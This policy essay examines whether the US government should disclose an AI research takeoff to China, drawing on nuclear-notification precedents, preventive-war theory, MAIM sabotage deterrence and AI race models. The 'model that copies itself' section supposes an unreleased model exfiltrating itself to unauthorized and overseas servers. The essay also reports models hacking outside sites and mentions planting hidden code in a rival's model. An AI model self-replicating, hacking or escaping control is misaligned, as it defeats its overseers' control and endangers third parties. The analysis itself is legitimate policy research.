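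The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbors when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow then admitted the accident. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. It applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government concerned must notify the countries at risk at once, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the likely course of events and the protective measures it has taken.

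China and the United States both belong to the convention, so Beijing has already accepted a duty to warn about one kind of dangerous technology. Reporting is mandatory for accidents at civilian reactors and voluntary for those involving nuclear weapons, although all five recognized nuclear powers, including China, said they intended to report these too. The convention also allows for uncertainty by requiring notice when a release is only likely, while the numerical AI proposal has no similar provision.

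The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed in September 1987 to create, come closest to what IAPS wants. The American center is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the defense ministry. Staff work around the clock and exchange written messages in fixed formats over a dedicated link. The centers' first duty was to carry the launch notices required by the 1971 agreement, and later treaties added thousands of messages about missiles, bases and inspections. Either government could also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. The 1987 agreement called for representatives of the two centers to meet at least once a year.

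Most of these messages are routine, and handling them keeps the staff in practice. They have also continued as relations worsened. When Russia suspended its last remaining strategic arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, it said it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Elmgren and Koh suggest a similar office for AI, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

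The centers had something to report every week because the two countries had agreed to limit and count their missiles. An AI channel would have no such agreement to report on. Officials could send test messages and discuss software flaws, but they would have little else to exchange unless the governments agreed to regularly share information about their AI industries.

### Chinese terms for a channel

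China's Communist Party and State Council issued a new national emergency plan in February 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the plan places "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside other kinds of disaster. The plan defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes, or may cause, serious harm to society and needs an emergency response. The definition therefore covers harm that has not yet occurred, as the nuclear convention does.

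A Chinese national standard adds detail for generative AI, with four levels of incident severity listed in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI. The highest level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Here the Chinese idea of an incident begins to differ from the American one. An American official would be unlikely to call Beijing about a rumor on social media, and might suspect a request for censorship if Beijing called about one.

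The term "loss of control" is also ambiguous. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* suggests that the Party may be leaning toward a broad meaning of human control, which would include preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Western debate focuses more on the danger of a superintelligence that nobody can stop. Kimmel points out that an agreement carries little weight if each side understands its terms differently.

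Chinese scholars nevertheless support notification. Xiao wants the two governments to tell each other about major safety incidents, AI-enabled cyberattacks, failures in critical infrastructure and "unexpected frontier model behavior". The last item is broader than anything in the IAPS definition, because a model can behave unexpectedly without endangering anyone. She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. In her view, officials in both countries make the decisions, but most of the people who understand the models work elsewhere.

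Cai Cuihong of Fudan University takes a similar position in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She supports notices of model accidents, technical failures and serious security incidents, but thinks core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips and military uses are unlikely to become a focus of cooperation soon. Her view would largely match that of an American who wanted to keep capabilities out of the channel.

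Her main condition is that the United States not define the frameworks for assessing risk alone. She said in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into such frameworks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Chinese suspicion on this point has a basis in American statements. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at her center, quotes Bessent as saying that Washington would put American best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world".

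A more official source, a social media account called Yuyuantantian that is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, repeated the demand in August. It wrote that the line between real security threats and mere technological competition "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties". It added that Washington first had to prove that its own companies obeyed the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The September agreement followed within a month, so Beijing evidently did not insist on the proof. It will probably insist longer on drawing the line jointly, because if Washington set the channel's threshold alone, it could decide what China hears.

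### When nothing has gone wrong

Under the IAPS definition, a takeoff that is going well isn't an incident. The models are doing what the company built them to do, nobody's life or property is in immediate danger, and no large-scale response is needed. The takeoff also builds up over months, which makes it more like the slow problems that Elmgren and Koh exclude than a single event. An American official could follow the procedure and tell Beijing nothing while the balance of power between the two countries changed.

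The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats "capabilities of concern", such as model autonomy, as a matter for voluntary information sharing among its members rather than incident reporting. Six American companies could therefore warn each other that models had become able to run research alone without the news reaching Beijing through the incident channel.

Routine use could even make matters worse. Suppose the two offices exchange a message every Monday, and the American one reports no incidents for five months while a takeoff is under way. Every message would be accurate, but when Chinese leaders learned of the takeoff, they would conclude that the channel had helped to deceive them. They might then disbelieve the next warning, which could concern an AI system loose on Chinese networks.

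Supporters can fairly reply that nobody designed the channel for announcing a takeoff, and that it is still useful without that function. It has a chance of surviving because it leaves out the subjects the two governments compete over. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the wider talks to avoid export controls and access to American models for the same reason. A president who wants to tell Xi about a takeoff can telephone him, and an incident office that has built some trust would make the call easier to follow up.

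The problem with this reply is that accidents and breakthroughs are likely to happen together. The systems most capable of escaping are the ones that can do research, and a company in a hurry would give them wide access to its computers. In July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites. Both companies paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

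### A model that copies itself

Suppose an American company's newest unreleased model takes over most of the company's research between January and March. Staff set the goals and approve the largest experiments, and the model does the rest. The American government knows this, but if it only has to report accidents and dangers, it doesn't have to notify China, because nothing has malfunctioned. That holds even if the company's lead over its Chinese rivals grew more in those three months than in the whole previous year.

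In April, the model copies itself onto company computers it had no permission to use. Engineers notice within an hour and delete the copy. The incident passes the first IAPS test because the behavior was unexpected, but it fails the others because no outsider was in danger and a few engineers dealt with it the same morning. Xiao's wording would cover the incident, whereas the Frontier Model Forum would call it a near miss, which companies might share voluntarily but would not formally report.

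On Friday an engineer finds another copy on a hosting company's server in Singapore. According to the logs, it has made further copies, and nobody knows where they are. Notice is now due under the IAPS definition, because the system is running on other people's property without permission, it has already shown that it can break into computers, and finding it will take many companies in several countries. The call to Beijing should come when the company realizes that it can't account for every copy, even if none has done harm. But the channel is voluntary, so an official who waited for proof of danger would break no rule.

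The call would come later under the numerical triggers. Suppose that on the following Monday a copy disrupts a Chinese hospital's computers for two hours. The 48-hour clock would start only then, so Beijing might hear on Wednesday about an attack that the hospital reported on Monday. A rule worded like the 1986 convention would have required notice on Friday at the latest, when spread across borders had become likely.

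The American message on Friday would have to help Chinese engineers find the copies, which is hard to do without describing the model. The engineers would need to know how large its files are and what hardware it needs, and from this they could estimate how much computing power had gone into it. They would also need to know which kinds of security it can defeat and whether it can work for days without human help. Someone would surely ask what it had been working on, and Beijing could guess at the automated research even if the Americans refused to answer.

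Washington would also be telling Beijing where to look for the most valuable software in the world. If a copy were on a server in Shenzhen, Chinese authorities could shut the server down, or disconnect it from the network and keep the copy to study. Fearing this, American officials might try to break into the server and erase the copy themselves. The channel is meant to keep Beijing from misreading acts like that.

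A government that planned to report dangers but hide capabilities would therefore end up disclosing both in this case. It would do so in a hurry, with its own system out of control, after months in which it could have explained itself calmly. When a small accident involves an ordinary product, a government can report the danger without revealing capabilities, and the middle position works as its supporters intend.

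### Ways to narrow the gap

The governments could lower the threshold. AI Safety in China describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese body with close ties to the Cyberspace Administration, that proposes international emergency protocols, including suspending risky experiments, once someone has identified a catastrophic risk. A takeoff could qualify before anything escaped, but only if both governments agreed that it was a catastrophic risk, and the government that was ahead might see it as a success.

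The Center for American Progress proposes that the two sides define a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing AI development. It takes the phrase from the CCTV account and hopes that a narrow definition can be broadened over time. But Beijing would probably see an American takeoff as a threat, while Washington would see it as competition, and their positions would be reversed if the company were Chinese.

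A measurable trigger might avoid that quarrel. For example, the two countries could agree to notify each other when AI had doubled the speed of research at any company, whether or not anyone thought this was dangerous. But METR's estimate for Anthropic covered such a wide range that a government wanting to stay silent could pick the low end.

The 1971 agreement also has a more modest clause that let either side ask the other questions. An AI version would let Beijing ask through the incident office, for example, whether AI systems now did most of the research at any American laboratory. Washington would commit only to reply by a certain time. It could refuse to answer, but Beijing would learn something from a refusal if the office normally answered within hours. American officials would also have to decide what to say before an accident forced them to.

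## Would the news provoke an attack?

Advisers who want a president to hide an AI takeoff from Beijing will warn that the Chinese might respond with force. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of how fear of future weakness leads to war. It implies that a state can have good reason to attack a rival that intends no harm, so assurances of peaceful intent during the call may not prevent an attack.

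### Why a weakening state might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some way of dividing them that each would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that this holds under very broad conditions. States sometimes fail to reach such a bargain because governments hide their strength and bluff about it, or because a government may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Fearon attributed preventive war to this inability to commit rather than to the shift in power itself.

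Suppose the United States is about to become far stronger than China. Washington wants to promise Beijing a fair share of the future, and Beijing wants to accept. But no court could enforce the promise, and a dominant Washington could break it with few consequences. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this leads to war. To keep the peace, the rising state must promise its rival at least as much as the rival could secure by fighting now. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break that promise later. The rival foresees this, so it fights before the shift happens.

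Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added in 2014 that power shifts this large and fast seldom come from ordinary economic growth. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that, in their view, the shifts big enough to matter come from a decision to build something, above all nuclear weapons. An AI takeoff also results from someone's decision to go ahead. A threat of attack can discourage a government from building if its rival can see the program. If the rival has to guess, it may attack a program that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

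### When an attack would pay

A simple version of Powell's argument shows what a disclosure would change. Suppose everything the two states dispute is worth 1 a year. If the rival attacks now, it wins with probability p and takes everything from then on, so it expects p a year. The war lasts one year, during which the rival loses c, and retaliation causes it a further one-time loss of K. Each year counts δ times as much as the year before, so 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Attacking is therefore worth p/(1 − δ) − c − K.

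If the rival waits, the most the leading state can concede this year is everything, or 1. From next year on, the takeoff has made the leading state strong, and the rival can expect only q a year, its chance of prevailing after the takeoff. Waiting is worth 1 + δq/(1 − δ). Comparing the two and multiplying through by (1 − δ), an attack pays when

p − δq > (1 − δ)(1 + c + K)

The left side measures how much power the rival stands to lose. The right side combines the costs of fighting with what the leading state can concede before the shift.

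Nobody has measured the real values, so the numbers here are illustrative. If p = 0.4, q = 0.05, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the left side is 0.4 − 0.045, or 0.355. If nobody retaliates, K is 0 and the right side is 0.13, so a rival that is certain of the takeoff should attack.

A rival would rarely be certain that the takeoff was real. If it gives that a probability b, its expected chance of prevailing later is 0.4 − 0.35b, and the left side becomes 0.04 + 0.315b. With no retaliation, attacking is better for the rival than waiting once b exceeds about 29 percent. That threshold rises quickly as retaliation becomes more severe.

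| One-off cost of retaliation (K) | Belief above which an attack pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | Never |

An attack is never worthwhile once K exceeds 2.25 years' worth of everything in dispute. Losing several large cities would surely be a greater loss than that.

Disclosure would affect the risk of attack mainly by raising b, the probability that China's leaders assign to an American takeoff. A call from the president might raise b from 15 percent to 90 percent. If the leaders thought they could attack without retaliation, the call would give them a reason to do so. They would already have that reason if leaks had raised b to 50 percent before the call. If they expected nuclear retaliation, the call would not change their decision.

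A message could also change the other numbers. If China believed that an American promise would leave it with a q of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the two sides of the condition would be equal even with no retaliation and complete certainty, and an attack would gain nothing. The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose the rival's chance of prevailing fell from 0.4 to 0.05 in ten equal yearly steps. The first step would give a left side of about 0.07, well short of 0.13, and the later ones would give less. The leading state could keep the peace by making concessions each year, which it cannot do when the whole drop comes at once.

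### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

MAIM turns this danger into a system of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a government watching a rival pursue superintelligence has to fear that the rival will either control the system and be able to overpower everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome would put the government's survival at risk, so they expected it to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They thought MAIM already described relations between the great powers, because advanced AI depends on large data centers that are fairly easy to disrupt.

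"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly severe attacks on a rival's AI projects. The series starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with a training run, then open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally physical strikes. The paper recommends that each government know in advance that the other is ready to escalate in this way, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack on a laboratory for the start of a general war. It also suggests building data centers away from cities.

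This advice on communication is mostly for the country making the threat. It calls for Beijing to make clear how it would respond to an American bid for dominance, but offers much less guidance to an American president who discovers such a bid at home. Its logic implies that Washington would invite sabotage if it called to say that a takeoff was under way and would continue. If Washington instead called to say that it had found a takeoff and halted it, it would be reporting the outcome the threat is meant to achieve.

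#### How likely is it to work?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by IAPS researcher Oscar Delaney, is the most careful attempt to quantify the argument. It divides the argument into three claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI), treating the United States as the leader.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this about 70 percent.
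- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. Delaney gives this about 60 percent.
- If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. Delaney also gives this about 60 percent.

Multiplied together, these estimates give MAIM roughly a 25 percent chance of slowing AI down as its proponents expect. A president worried that a phone call might provoke an attack would care more about the first two claims, which together imply a 42 percent chance of a damaging Chinese attack. Delaney does not estimate the effect of disclosure, but it would mostly change the probability of the first claim. If the call raised that probability to 90 percent, the chance of a damaging attack would rise to 54 percent. If the call reassured Beijing and lowered it to 40 percent, the chance would fall to 24 percent. These shifts are hypothetical, but they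 show that what the president says could matter more than whether the president calls.

The estimates are one researcher's judgment, and multiplying them assumes the claims are more independent than they are. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back hard.

#### What the critics say

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined MAIM in the month it appeared and treated it as an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a government to act before the danger arrives, so someone has to decide when a research program has gone too far.

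The point at which China would attack may be impossible to identify. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threats of sabotage would deter anyone and worries that they would keep both countries ready to strike at short notice. Mazarr would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Delaney adds that the leading country could expand its data centers and training runs so gradually that no single step provoked a response. One reply is that vague lines can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it were sure that none would. Another reply is that China would start with cyberattacks, which would show where the line is and leave time to negotiate.

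The lack of a red line is also the strongest argument against disclosure. If Chinese leaders cannot tell when a takeoff has begun, they may debate for months and do nothing. A call from the American president would settle the debate and give the officials who favored sabotage a date to act on.

Other critics doubt that China would want to attack. It might expect to copy the American system quickly or steal it, and sabotage would damage the thing it hoped to steal. Delaney counters that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models. Critics also object that striking a rival's civilian companies lies far outside normal behavior between great powers. The reply is that accepted ideas can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Delaney reports that Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have since described the comparison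 with nuclear weapons as loose and said that their argument stands without it.

Game theory lends MAIM some support, though mostly by showing how badly the race could go. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Both end up with less growth than if they had cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the contest less stable. The prospects for cooperation improve when the model includes dangers the two countries share, such as misuse and misaligned AI. As with the condition above, the results depend on the payoffs the modeler chooses, but they suggest that a message about shared danger is more likely to encourage cooperation than one about American strength.

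### Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side?

Everything so far assumes that a takeoff would leave the rival nearly helpless. Fearon disputes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI would not let a country escape nuclear retaliation, and so would not let it conquer a nuclear power.

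His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous to attempt. To change that, an AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. The targeted country could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by flipping coins, which no intelligence could predict. If its enemy had a perfect missile defense, it could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities.

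If Fearon is right, China could still protect its vital interests after an American takeoff, so q would stay much higher than 0.05. K would also be large, because the United States would keep its nuclear weapons whatever happened to its laboratories. Both changes make open war a poor choice. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, also finds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

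Chinese leaders might not see it that way. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, warns there that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. According to Import AI, RAND similarly concluded that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will give a decisive and lasting advantage. American technology companies have been telling the public for years that AGI will give such an advantage.

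*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which American participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought being first would give an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Chinese officials who believed the same might reason the same way.

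#### The leader might attack too

A country with a takeoff under way may itself want to use force to stop its rival from catching up. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in each. But they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

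A Chinese leader who received the call would have to wonder whether Chinese laboratories were the next target. American policy papers would not reassure him. Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, with options that include military strikes on data centers. He also wants diplomatic channels with Beijing on the same subject. If China were the one disclosing a takeoff, it would be calling a government whose advisers had already proposed an exercise that considers such strikes.

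### Which attacks could stop a takeoff

An attack can be useful even if it only delays a company. A six-month delay would cut an eight-month lead to two months. Delaney lists six kinds of action, from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and expects each to be less likely than the one before.

A cyberattack could corrupt a training run or shut down the machines. The company would restore the model from a backup, so the delay might be days or weeks unless the damage went unnoticed. Saboteurs could cut the cables or wreck the electrical equipment that feeds a data center. Large power transformers are built to order, so losing them could close a site for many months, but a company with several sites would move its work elsewhere.

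An attacker could also kill leading researchers, but this would achieve less than usual during a takeoff because AI systems would already be doing most of the research.

Making the United States doubt its own model could be easier than any of these options. Chinese hackers might plant hidden code in an American model, or Beijing could claim that they had. Delaney points out that the United States might then be afraid to use the model for anything sensitive. Engineers would have to search for a flaw that might not exist, and they could never be sure the model was safe.

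A missile strike would do far more damage and carry far greater risks. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and that the United States could not tell during the flight whether they did. An American president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch a nuclear counterattack in response to a strike aimed at computers. High-altitude nuclear explosions could ruin electronics across the continent and set AI development back by years, but they would amount to an attack on the whole country.

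This is why sabotage is the more plausible response to a disclosure. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is an even chance that the takeoff is real, and the same chance that a covert operation would delay it by a year. With the same illustrative numbers as before, a year's delay would be worth 0.9 × 0.35, or 0.315, and the expected gain would be a quarter of that, about 8 percent of a year's stakes. That is too little to justify a war between nuclear powers, but the resources needed for a hacking operation might be a minute fraction of it. The calculation changes only if the United States is likely to identify the attackers and retaliate.

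Mueller calls identifying the attacker a critical issue for any strategy that relies on threats of punishment. A government that expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter it either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI if the leader's AI is damaged too. But Mueller adds that attacks small enough to deny may also be too small to achieve much.

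Stuxnet, the best-known example of such sabotage, supports him. This computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010 by making them spin at the wrong speeds while operators saw normal readings. It took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the machines within about a year. That was a modest delay for a nuclear program that needed many years, but a year would be an enormous delay in a takeoff expected to last months. The attackers would not have years to prepare, however, unless they had started before anyone disclosed anything.

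### What governments have done before

Governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear program and have sometimes done it. These cases are the closest precedents for an attack to stop an AI takeoff.

#### The United States and China, 1963–64

In July 1963 John F. Kennedy worried that China would soon have a nuclear bomb. He told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help stop China from getting one, or at least accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American planners studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

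A 1964 State Department study argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. It predicted that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because American forces would remain far superior and Chinese leaders would be cautious. The United States could not be sure it had located all the facilities, and a strike would probably delay the program by only a few years. That September, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

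The Americans held back even though China could not have retaliated against an American city. In terms of the condition, they expected q to stay high. The case is encouraging only if a rival today could be persuaded that a takeoff would change as little.

#### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel's leaders feared that a nuclear-armed Iraq could destroy their small country, and they had limited time to act because they wanted to strike before the reactor held radioactive fuel.

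Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so Israel had little reason to fear retaliation when it bombed the reactor. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid. Iraq then put more money and people into a secret nuclear program, and some historians think the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to get the bomb. Others think the raid delayed Iraq significantly. A single reactor was also a far easier target than an AI company with several data centers and copies of its model.

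#### Iran, 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missiles, commanders and scientists on June 13, 2025. Nine days later the United States bombed three sites, including the enrichment plant deep inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after giving notice. A ceasefire began on June 24.

Early American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years, and inspectors lost track of uranium that Iran had already enriched close to weapons grade. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and by March 2026 the United States and Iran were in conflict again. That month Iran bombed Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, so computing sites have already become targets in war.

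This result fits Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) objection, in *The Armed Peace*, that the theory never explains how fighting removes the problem that caused the war. If the rising state survives, it can rebuild, and its promises are no more believable than before. A damaged American laboratory would still have its researchers and records, and the attack would give the US government a strong motive to finish the work in secret.

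#### Attacks on nuclear powers

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when it was bombed, and China had none in 1963. The nearest precedent for considering an attack on a nuclear-armed country is the Soviet Union's conflict with China in 1969. After border fighting that spring, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. China had been testing nuclear weapons for five years, but its arsenal was small. The Soviet Union had overwhelming superiority but did not attack, and the two sides began talks in September.

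A more recent event suggests that nuclear weapons don't deter every attack on the country that has them. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. Ukraine had little to lose by provoking Russia, which had invaded it three years earlier, whereas China and the United States would risk starting a war. But a planner in either country could still conclude that a limited attack on a nuclear power's territory is possible without nuclear retaliation.

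The record gives good reason to doubt that either country would bomb the other's data centers after a phone call. It is less useful for judging the risk of sabotage, because the most successful operations may never have become public.

### What the message could do about it

Leaving Beijing uncertain could either encourage or discourage an attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, not knowing what AGI can do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Disclosure would remove some of that uncertainty, along with any caution it had produced.

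The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertainty is the greater danger. In the 2025 collection, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period when nobody knows how far the others have got, and that a faster, more open race could be more stable. Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. A private disclosure would address the uncertainty that worries Kreps without requiring anyone to speed up.

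Mueller's more specific advice to a country ahead of a nervous rival is to avoid overselling what AGI can do. An American president could tell Xi that AI now does most of the research at one company, without talking about winning. He could add that nothing about the system puts China's nuclear forces at risk, if that is true. Such a statement would be meant to influence q, which determines whether Beijing has anything to fight over.

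It would still run into Powell's problem, because the president would be promising restraint on behalf of a future government with far more power. As a possible remedy, Delaney mentions that the United States could build into its models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have them block any attempt to train a successor without it. That would bind later presidents in a way that no treaty could. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would need to check that the rule was there.

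Before it calls, the leading state can also make an attack less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient without limiting how fast it advances. Spare equipment and well-guarded backups threaten nobody and reduce what a saboteur could gain. Delaney points out that some supporters of MAIM might instead prefer to keep security below the highest level, so that rivals could see what was happening and use hackers instead of missiles. A president about to disclose a takeoff would find this hard to accept, because weaker security would also let China steal the model.

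Disclosure would also change how each side interpreted ordinary accidents. Data centers catch fire and lose power, and training runs fail for reasons that take engineers weeks to find. If one of these happened shortly after the call, American officials would suspect China, and some would want to retaliate before they had proof. They would need investigators who could identify the cause quickly, and a way to ask Beijing about it in the meantime.

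## Would the news start a panicked race?

A rival that decides against sabotage still has to decide how fast to work. If Beijing learned that an American company had a takeoff under way, it could order its own laboratories to skip safety tests and let their models run experiments with less supervision. Washington would expect this and might cut short the planned tests of the American system. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this position the "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first.

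### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

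A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 in a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

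s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower. Its safety is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus its safety.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the top row, a leader that chose a safety of 0.4 would lose to a follower with a safety just under 0.1. The follower would accept a 90 percent chance of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it. The results also match the paper's formula for the average risk. When μ and e are both 1, two random capabilities differ by a third on average, and the formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster.

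This suggests that, as far as racing is concerned, disclosing a takeoff is dangerous when the lead is narrow but not when it is very wide, although a very wide lead might also tempt the follower to attack. A president can't change the size of the lead by telephoning Xi, but the call could affect enmity, and halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. The follower's enmity is what matters, because the leader cuts precautions only to stay ahead of a follower that is willing to take risks. If Beijing believed that China would be secure and prosperous after an American success, the American company could test its system more thoroughly.

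### Is it safer not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues are best known for concluding that information can make a race more dangerous. They compare teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that don't know even that. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
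| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% |

A government that has discovered a takeoff knows something about its own position, so the top row no longer applies. Disclosure would move the two sides from the middle row, where teams know only their own capability, toward the bottom row, where they know everyone's. That raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the last. In the middle row, strong teams play safe and weak ones take chances. In the bottom row, even two strong teams will take chances if they are close together, but a team with a clear lead can relax.

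In that model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. The better performer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is the difference in performance and m is what the paper calls decisiveness. With a gap of 0.1, the better performer wins 55 percent of the time if m is 2, 65 percent if m is 6, and 95 percent if m is 30.

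They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety increases the chance of winning by more. Revealing capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high, at least between hostile states. In their main simulation, the effect reverses when m is about 6.

A race during a takeoff would probably be highly decisive, since a small lead in automated research could compound every month. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect that people who anticipate faster progress will think the race is more decisive, so the news itself could increase the temptation to cut corners. This is the best argument against disclosure from the models, but it applies mainly to rivals that are close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest offering technology or other benefits to weak rivals that are far behind, to keep them out of the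 race.

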